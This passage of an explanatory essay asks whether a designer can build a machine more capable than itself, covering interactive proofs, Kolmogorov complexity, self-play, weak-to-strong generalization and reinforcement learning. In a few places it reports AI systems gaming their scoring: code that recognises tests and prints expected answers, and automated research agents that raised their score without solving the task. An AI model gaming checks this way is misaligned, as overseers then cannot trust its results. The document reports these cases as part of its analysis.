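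In one realistic case, a program writes code and is scored on whether its code passes a fixed set of tests. Most of the code that passes may be good, but a more extensive search may turn up code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Averaging several judges does not help if they all use the same tests. A judge may also be accurate about ordinary work but unreliable about work better than its own, which is the range that matters for the creator limit. Researchers have tested this by having weaker language models supervise stronger ones.

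### Checking an answer and finding one

For some tasks, a weak judge can be completely reliable. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in an afternoon without knowing how he found it.

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether a round trip through 30 cities can be shorter than 5,000 kilometres. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ round trips, but checking one means adding up 30 distances.

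This does not prove that finding a solution is harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. Even when a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, a "no" answer may not be. If a machine claims that no round trip is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, no known method guarantees a short proof of that claim for every set of cities. A designer can therefore easily confirm that a machine's route is shorter than his own, but may be unable to confirm that it is the shortest.

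Mathematical proof works in a similar way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This takes no mathematical insight, so the program can check a proof by a person or machine far cleverer than the people who wrote the program. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the claim someone meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so someone who forgets this may get a valid proof of a different claim.

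Proofs can also be too long for the judge to read. A judge may still be able to test them by asking questions. Consider the expression g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy. A powerful but untrustworthy machine, the prover, claims that its values add up to 13 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. A weak verifier can test the claim in a few steps:

1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends the result as a formula in x, which should be 7x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13.
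2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, and works out that the formula gives 38.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which should be 16y + 11. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 11 and 27, add up to 38.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4. The formula gives 75, and the verifier works out g(5, 4) directly and also gets 75.

If the prover had claimed 14, the correct formula, 7x + 3, would have failed the first check, so the prover would have had to send a different one. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most. Unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the direct calculation at the end would show that the claim was false.

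With two variables this saves no work. With 50 variables, however, there are more than a quadrillion values to add up but only 50 rounds of questions. If the verifier picks from a billion numbers each time and the formulas are still straight lines, a false claim survives with a probability of at most 1 in 20 million. (In practice the verifier uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

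In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, used this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of problems in which a fast verifier with random numbers can confirm true claims by questioning a prover of unlimited power, and will reject false ones with high probability. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins many board games with perfect play, on boards of any size, if the number of moves is suitably limited. A verifier that could never work out the winner itself can therefore usually detect a prover's false claim about who wins.

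The theorem is the strongest formal evidence that a judge can be much weaker than what it judges, but its assumptions are demanding. The claim must have an exact mathematical form, the verifier must know the rules well enough to do the final calculation, and the prover must not be able to predict the random numbers. The prover also needs enough computing power to answer, and hard problems may require more than any real machine will have.

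Many important tasks do not meet these conditions. Nobody can quickly and easily check whether a pension reform will work well for 30 years, whether a drug will cause harm decades later, or whether a novel or a research programme is worth pursuing. Ashby's example of a social problem was finding an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Officials can count all three, but each trial would take years and use real people. Ashby suggested searching in a model instead, which is much faster but adds the model's errors to the judge's. The targets also omit things such as personal freedom, so a permanent curfew might meet the crime target.

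### Improvement that continues past the designer

Selecting repeatedly is often more effective than selecting once from a large batch. Suppose a designer makes 1,000 variants of the best design so far, judges them with r = 0.5 and keeps the highest-scoring one. Most changes to a good design make it worse, so assume the average variant is 1 standard deviation below its parent. The selected variant is then on average 0.62 standard deviations better than the parent (1.62 minus 1). After five rounds and 5,000 candidates, the total gain is 3.1 standard deviations. To gain as much in a single round, the designer would need about two billion candidates from the original distribution.

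If the average variant is 2 standard deviations below its parent, each round makes the design 0.38 standard deviations worse on average, and the designer should keep the parent. Repeated improvement can therefore reach the designer's level only if the designer can still find and recognise better variants as the design approaches it.

Chalmers calls a method that meets the first of these conditions extendible, meaning that it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents do not get cleverer children by becoming better at reproduction. Copying a brain in software is not extendible beyond a certain point either, because even a perfect copy is only another human mind. Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can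 usually improve a program or a learning procedure, or run it for longer.

Chalmers uses this to argue that machines more intelligent than any human would follow soon after machines of human level, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevented it. He allows that the argument could fail in two ways, though he finds neither very plausible. Humans might be at or near a maximum of intelligence, at least in the sense that there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. Or people's ability to create intelligence might run out exactly at their own level, which is the creator limit. It would be a strange coincidence if a method that had worked all the way up to the human level stopped there. A method does have a reason to stop near that level if its results are judged by a person or against a collection of human work, but not if they are judged by a proof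 checker.

So far the designer has been the same person, but in the sequence Good imagined, each machine designs the next. Chalmers requires each machine in that sequence to exceed its designer by at least as much as the first machine exceeded its own.

For the sequence to continue, each increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising point to attack. More intelligent machines might not be better designers, or the returns might diminish. In his example, an increase of 10 per cent in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none becomes more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting point. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for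 one kind of system, over enough steps to get far beyond humans.

The machine may also take over as judge. If its judgement improves along with its designs, r rises and each round of selection yields more. But if it misjudges some quality, it may choose successors that share the mistake and pass it on, with nobody outside the sequence to notice. An external check such as a proof checker or the result of a game avoids this, but only for the tasks it covers.

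Chalmers separates abilities that help a machine build better machines, such as programming, from other abilities that people care about. The second kind will grow only if they are correlated with the first. He thinks this is more likely for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he expects calculation to correlate with measured intelligence more closely than wisdom does. Programs are also much easier to test than wisdom. Machines that designed and tested their own successors might therefore far surpass their original designers in programming while improving little in wisdom.

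## Whether information theory limits what a designer can produce

A program can generate its own candidates and score them by fixed rules, as in self-play, where a system learns from games against copies of itself. Because everything such a program ends up with follows from what it started with, some critics conclude that it cannot gain anything, and that no designer can build a machine that contains more than the designer does. They can prove part of this by measuring what a machine contains in bits, but the proof is about the length of programs rather than what programs can do, which is what the creator limit concerns.

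### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500000)` uses 18 characters, or 144 bits, to produce a million-digit string of 01 repeated 500,000 times. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far more long strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

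The choice of programming language matters little because it changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a translator that lets a program in one language run in another.

A simple theorem limits the complexity of a program's output. Suppose program p, running on input d, outputs x. Someone could then write a program for x in three parts: the shortest program for p, the shortest program for d, and a fixed instruction to unpack both and run p on d. (Each part has to mark its own end, so that the computer knows where the next one begins.) The shortest program for x cannot be longer than this one, so

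K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed instruction. If p has a complexity of 1 million bits and d of 10 million, the complexity of the output is at most about 11 million bits, even if the output fills a whole disk.

### The closed-system argument

Putting the designer in the place of p gives an argument for the creator limit:

1. A designer who receives no information from outside can produce only machines about as complex as he is.
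2. A more intelligent machine must be more complex.
3. Therefore such a designer cannot produce a machine more intelligent than himself.

The first premise roughly follows from the theorem, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the designer. No theorem supports the second.

In a mailing-list message titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) used a version of the first premise to argue against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system gets better at improving itself. He wrote that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Taken literally, this is false. McCabe (2008), in a reply with the same title, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Its descendants are all different, but only finitely many machines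 are no more complex than the first, so at some point a machine in the line must build one more complex than itself.

The increase is tiny, because the first machine and the number n are enough to describe the nth machine. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a proof by Mahoney that gives the same result for programs that really improve. Mahoney defines a goal as a rule that assigns a score to every output. A self-improving program outputs a successor that does better on the same goal, the successor does likewise, and so on without end. After n steps, complexity has grown only in proportion to log n, because anyone who has the first program and knows n can get the nth program by running the sequence. Writing down the number one billion, with a marker for its end, takes about 41 bits, which is less than six letters of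 ordinary text. A billion rounds of self-improvement therefore add at most about 41 bits, apart from a fixed constant.

Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge. That conclusion depends on Mahoney's strict assumptions. In his message, Mahoney excluded any outside information on how to improve and any test of fitness that the agents had not chosen themselves. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a later exchange in which he wrote that self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start". The agents have to know from the start what the goal is, how to compute it and how to test their progress. He therefore did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as self-improvement. He also conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would do better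 with more time.

Another argument on Mahoney's list, which needs no measure of complexity, is that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it, the rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. By the same reasoning, a newborn baby who will become an engineer can already design a bridge. The proof depends on ignoring the difference between what a system can do now and what it could become. The claim about testing also fails wherever an answer is easier to check than to find.

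### Ability without complexity

Complexity is a poor measure of ability, although the second premise of the closed-system argument treats it as one. A file of coin tosses is more complex than almost any useful program of the same length, but it does nothing. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on the closed-system argument, explains that purposeless changes are the fastest way to raise Kolmogorov complexity. A short statement of purpose may be enough to describe deliberate changes to an organism, while random changes have to be listed one by one. Overwriting parts of a chess program at random would make it more complex and ruin its play.

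Ability can also increase with little increase in complexity. McCabe observes that a billion personal computers are probably not much more complex than one, although they can do far more work. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A successor no more complex than its predecessor may still be better, for instance because it finds the same answers in a minute instead of a year.

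The board game Go is an extreme case. A student could write a perfect Go player in a few hundred lines of code. The program would contain the rules and instructions to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. It would take up about 100,000 bits, one ten-thousandth of the billion bits that Mahoney estimates a human brain can learn. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the program would never finish on any real computer, and no human could write down the best move for each position. The complete list of best moves still has a complexity of no more than about 100,000 bits, because the short program would produce it if given enough time.

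Self-play shows the same thing in a real machine. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random weights, and became stronger than any human player. If its random numbers came from a generator that starts from a short number, called a seed, anyone with the training program and the seed could in principle reproduce the final weights exactly. Training would then have added almost nothing to the machine's Kolmogorov complexity. Bigelow's objection that noise adds no information is therefore correct in its strict form if the noise comes from such a generator, but the machine still becomes stronger, so the second premise is false.

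### What computation adds

The trained player has gained something that Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring an object's logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces the object takes to run. (The exact definition allows programs a few bits longer than the shortest, since one of them might be much faster.) A million coin tosses are complex but shallow, because the shortest program contains the results and prints them. A million digits of 01 repeated are simple and also shallow. A list of perfect Go moves is simple but probably deep, though nobody has proved this, and someone might still discover a short program that plays perfectly and quickly.

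Bennett also proved that no fast process, even a random one, is likely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This limits what a designer can produce in a given amount of computing time. A designer with more computing time can produce deeper objects without being more intelligent.

Depth measures how long an object takes to produce, which is not the same as how much someone can learn from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Finzi and colleagues, proposes a measure of the second quantity, called epiplexity, for an observer with limited time. One way to calculate it is as follows:

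1. Consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data and runs within the time limit.
2. For each one, add the length of the program to the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions.
3. Choose the program with the lowest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are what the observer has to treat as noise.

Suppose a file is 1,000,000 bits long and the best program for predicting it is 50,000 bits long. If the program's predictions shorten the record of the file to 600,000 bits, the total is 650,000 bits and the epiplexity is the length of the program, 50,000 bits. A file of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than chance. A file of 01 repeated also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

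How much information a player needs depends on how much time they have. With unlimited time, a player could work out the best moves in Go from the rules alone. A player who has to move within a minute also needs thousands of other facts, such as which groups of stones will survive an attack. These facts all follow from the rules, but a program that stores them is longer than one that stores only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore concludes that computation can create information, and that a model can learn more information than is contained in the process that generated its data. This does not contradict the bound on K(x), which assumes unlimited time.

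*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crashes. A learner who has the simulator's code may have little left to learn from the prices it generates, while one who sees only the prices may have to discover how falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further.

Epiplexity comes closer to measuring ability than Kolmogorov complexity does, but it depends on the time limit, and the structure it measures need not be useful. In experiments, *Compositional Objectives* (2026) found that how well an observer could predict a trained representation sometimes didn't match how useful it was to a later learner. The theorems about epiplexity therefore do not prove that data with more epiplexity will produce a more capable machine.

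### What the outside world adds

A machine can work out everything that follows from the rules of Go by computation alone, but it needs new input to learn the height of a mountain that nobody has measured. Mahoney estimates that the human genome contains about 10 million bits and that a brain can learn about a billion. On these figures, at least 99 per cent of what a person can know comes from experience.

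A language model's input is far larger. Suppose engineers train one on 10 trillion words, and each word adds one bit that the rest of the text doesn't imply. K(d) is then 10 trillion bits, 10,000 times what Mahoney thinks a brain can learn. The bound still holds, but it is much too high to keep the machine at its designer's level. McCabe considers the issue moot because the input to any real device is enormously complex.

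Critics also cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem about what an observation can reveal. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state it for three variables X, Y and Z, where Z depends on X only through Y:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases. Identifying the disease takes 3 bits. A blood test shows only which of two groups of four the disease belongs to, which provides 1 bit. No doctor or machine, however intelligent, can get more than 1 bit about the disease from that result, though a second test could provide more.

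The inequality sets the same limit for designer and machine if they have the same evidence, so it does not rule out the machine making better use of that evidence. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros containing a single 1. If the list has 1,024 entries, knowing the position of the 1 gives 10 bits of information. A learner with time to inspect only half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average, while a faster learner could get all 10 from the same list.

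### Learning from its own output

Without outside evidence or an outside test, a model can fail to improve at all. Zenil and colleagues consider a model Q whose successor R learns only to imitate it. R's average prediction error on Q's output is the entropy of Q, which R cannot change, plus a term that measures how much R differs from Q. That term is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q.

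Even copying loses diversity when the sample is finite. Suppose each generation adopts the frequencies it finds in 1,000 random outputs of the previous one. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that on average it falls by a thousandth of its current value each generation. After 1,000 generations, about 37 per cent of it is left. This is a theorem about repeated sampling, and real training is more complicated, but it shows how rare outputs can disappear.

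Surprisingly little outside data is enough to correct an error. In another of their models, each generation mixes its predecessor's output with data from the world, and the error eventually vanishes even if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error remains for ever.

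The theorem about pure imitation does not apply to self-play, because the rules of the game determine who wins, whatever the players believe. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about programs that a computer can time and proofs that a checker can verify. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey, reports that language models already train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has also discovered algorithms that developers use in building AI. The theorem does not apply to AlphaEvolve either, because it runs and scores its candidates.

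The subtitle of the paper by Zenil and colleagues goes much further than these theorems, claiming that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". Symbolic model synthesis means building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories. Zenil and colleagues accept that a neural network can do this, so a language model that writes a program and tests it might qualify.

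Part of the paper's evidence is a test of whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The test compared 26 models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that gave this code a 10 per cent weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. This is good evidence that these models do not approximate the ideal method. But the models had at most 35 billion parameters, and a system can improve without predicting in the ideal way.

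A better reason for caution is that a system that improves across many fields may also have to improve its own tests. If one model both generates the proposals and judges them, its scores can rise merely because its judgements match its proposals more closely. Zenil and colleagues make this argument about what self-improvement requires, but it has not been proved.

### Building a predictor and proving that it works

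Ability does require complexity for one kind of task, predicting sequences. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that output endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor with unlimited time and data sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof is short:

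1. Take any predictor p. At each step, run it on the digits so far and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. The result is a sequence about which p is always wrong.
3. The program for this sequence consists of p and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. If K(p) + c were n or less, the sequence would be one of those that p is supposed to learn. Therefore K(p) must be greater than n − c.

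Predictors of about this size exist. For n = 1,000, Legg's construction needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. It includes the exact number of programs up to 1,000 bits long that output endless sequences. No general method can compute this count for every n.

The bound K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c now imposes some limit, because a short program without complex input can't produce a predictor this powerful. But Legg also proved that the extra complexity is needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. For the hundredth digit, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. The short predictor would run far too slowly to be useful, so computing time is again the practical obstacle.

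Legg's second main theorem is that no consistent formal system able to express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n" can prove it of any particular predictor once n is above some number m, which depends on the system. If the system could, a short program could search its proofs until it found such a proof, then output the predictor that the proof was about. The program would have to include a description of the formal system and n, which takes only about 20 bits if n is a million. But by the first theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence up to that complexity has no program much shorter than a million bits, so there is no such proof.

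Legg estimates that m is about 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. A stronger formal system could prove more, but it would have its own limit. Predictors of this power exist, so a machine could be one even though nobody could prove it within the given system. Legg concludes that beyond some point, researchers have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

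This matters for self-improving machines because they can use either proofs or tests to decide which changes to keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites part of its own code only after proving that the change is useful, so it would miss any improvement it could not prove useful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher scores on programming benchmarks. These agents can keep a change that nobody knows how to prove useful, but a high score may be misleading.

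Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as a further obstacle to testing. The theorem implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as solving a certain problem. It does not rule out showing that a particular program has the property, or gathering evidence that it does, as chess players do when they judge an opponent by the results of many games.

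### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer, that there is a "critical size" for machines that build other machines. Machines below this size build simpler ones, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

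Von Neumann supported this with the design of a machine that reproduces itself. The machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes the other three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, and the constructor then follows one copy to build a new machine from loose parts. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the machine copies it without interpreting it.

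The design proves that a machine can build another as complex as itself. Random errors in the tape may even make a descendant more complex, and selection can keep the useful changes. But von Neumann never defined the critical size exactly or proved where it lies. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to ability than to program length.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, based on introspection, which they define as a program's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own code and simulate itself for a limited number of steps. This partly answers Yampolskiy's objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, since a program's code may take up much less memory than the program uses while running.

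Introspective programs are therefore provably possible, but whether self-improvement requires them is unproven. Zhang and colleagues propose that it does in their Introspection Threshold Conjecture, under which a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it begins with this kind of introspection. They add that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models are below the threshold, citing experiments in which models revised their own answers. The gains levelled off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often made the answers worse. A simpler explanation is that the models had no reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. Evolution also counts against a general threshold of this kind, because it produced more intelligent organisms for hundreds of millions of years before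 any of them understood genetics. The conjecture is more plausible for a system that must improve without an outside test.

Yampolskiy suggests that a system may become less able to understand itself as it grows more complex, and remarks that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. People do not fully understand their own brains either, or the language models they train. But they have made each generation of models more capable than the last by changing the training and testing the results, and a machine could use the same method to build a more capable successor.

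## Machines that outperformed their teachers

Engineers have trained many machines that outperform their teachers. Some learned from the results of games, others from the moves of weak players, the labels of a weaker model or the output of a proof checker. How far each machine surpassed its teacher depended heavily on which of these it learned from.

### Learning from the results of games

Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which learned to play better than he did, practised against itself without anyone having to judge its play. One copy, called Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while a second copy, Beta, kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights and the contest started again. If Alpha kept losing, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play.

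AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, applied the same principle to Go on a far larger scale. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the position, using the network's output to decide which continuations to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
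2. The program plays the move that the search favours and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which is therefore stronger.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a program that began with random moves and reached a superhuman level within a few days, after about five million games. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. The program then beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to 0. If it had a 97 per cent chance of winning each game, it would have won all 100 only about one time in 20, so its chance in each game was probably higher.

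The earlier AlphaGo had studied 30 million moves by human experts before it played against itself, according to Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. AlphaGo Zero differed from it in other ways too, so their match alone does not show that studying human moves held the earlier program back. DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better Go after a day of training.

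People can learn some of what such a program discovers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess in the same way. They searched its network for ideas that are rare in human games, kept those they could teach to another network, and found positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions illustrating the same ideas.

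Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things that people do not, but nothing that people could not understand. The evidence does not establish the second claim, because the study's method discarded whatever another network could not learn, so an unteachable idea would never have reached the grandmasters. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

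### Imitating weaker players

A system trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The networks did no search, and nothing in the data marked which moves were good. The researchers trained separate models on players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, all amateur levels. The models trained on the two weaker groups reached roughly 1,500, higher than any player they had learned from.

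The model can outperform its teachers because of how it picks a move from its predictions. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model plays each move as often as its teachers would. As T falls below 1, it increasingly favours the most likely move.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the players find the best move in some position, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad moves. At T = 1 the model finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, like its average teacher. Setting T = 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for the best move and 0.0001 for each bad one. The model then finds the best move almost 98 per cent of the time.

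In effect the players vote on every move. Different players make different mistakes, which splits the vote for bad moves, while many choose the good move. The vote fails when too many players make the same mistake. If half the players fall into a trap that 40 per cent would avoid, a model at a temperature near zero falls into it every time and does worse than the average player. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

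Voting is also limited, because it can pick out the best of what the teachers already do but won't favour a brilliant move that hardly any of them would play. The chess models therefore exceeded each of their teachers, but not necessarily what the same players could have achieved by voting. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this limit, because its training rewarded winning moves even if few people would have played them.

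Language models can also outperform every person whose writing they learned from by combining the knowledge of different specialists. A model that has learned law from lawyers and medicine from doctors may be worse than the best of them in each field but still answer more questions correctly across both fields than any one of them.

### Labels from a weaker model

People who supervise a system more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong answers to learn from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study that OpenAI released in 2023, imitated this situation with two language models. The experiment has three parts:

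1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. The small model labels new questions, mistakes included, and the researchers train a large model on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, which shows how well it could have done.

Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

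where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students consistently did better than their teachers. In one test the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training that let the student stay confident in its own answers when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On language tasks the student then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, a model between the two in capability. The students closed much less of the gap between their teachers' performance and their own full ability when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

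Most of this ability came from GPT-4's original training, which had already taught it a great deal about language. The labels mainly indicated which task to perform. A student can ignore mistakes that look random given what it knows, but it may learn to reproduce systematic ones. The experiment shows that a learner can be more accurate than its labels, but not that weak supervision can create an ability the learner lacks.

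*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for problems with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the weak teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and they disagree by 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that reproduces every label never disagrees with the teacher and has no guaranteed gain, so training for too long on the teacher's labels can be harmful. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality remains one of the main limits.

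By 2026 AI agents were searching for better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people first spent seven days adapting four earlier methods to a pair of small models, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the agents outperformed human researchers. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112.

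After each experiment, a server also sent the agents a score for how much of the gap they had recovered. Calculating that score requires the correct answers, which real supervisors of a superhuman machine would lack. The agents therefore had reliable feedback in their search for a training method, even though the student had a weak teacher.

Results were weaker outside the setting where the agents had that score. Their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One had the student choose the most common answer to a mathematics question, which was usually correct, without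 consulting the teacher. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Modern language models get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards attempts that pass an automatic check. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already had more reliably.

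*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. Its main measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but the base models they started from often overtook them when k was large.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

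The study also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that six popular training algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger model's output, did add new reasoning patterns. But it requires a stronger model, so it cannot explain how the strongest model exceeds all the others.

A base model could in principle produce almost anything, because it gives every sequence of words some probability, however small. Ashby's cubic centimetre of air also produced every true equation of a certain length, though air has no mathematical ability, and AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have played a brilliant game by chance. Calling the base model an upper bound is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is small enough for someone to actually make them.

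For long tasks, that number soon becomes impractically large. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model can do each one, but gets it right only half the time. It completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts, which for practical purposes is never. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95 per cent a step, the model completes the proof in 36 per cent of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, meaning problems ordered to help learning. Order might matter because if a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain no success, and the training program has nothing to reward. If the model trains on easier problems first and its chance rises to 5 per cent, more than half of such batches will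 contain a success.

The 2025 result is good evidence that common methods of the time mostly strengthened abilities the models already had. It is weak evidence of a permanent limit, since reinforcement learning in Go started from a network that could barely play.

### Open problems in mathematics

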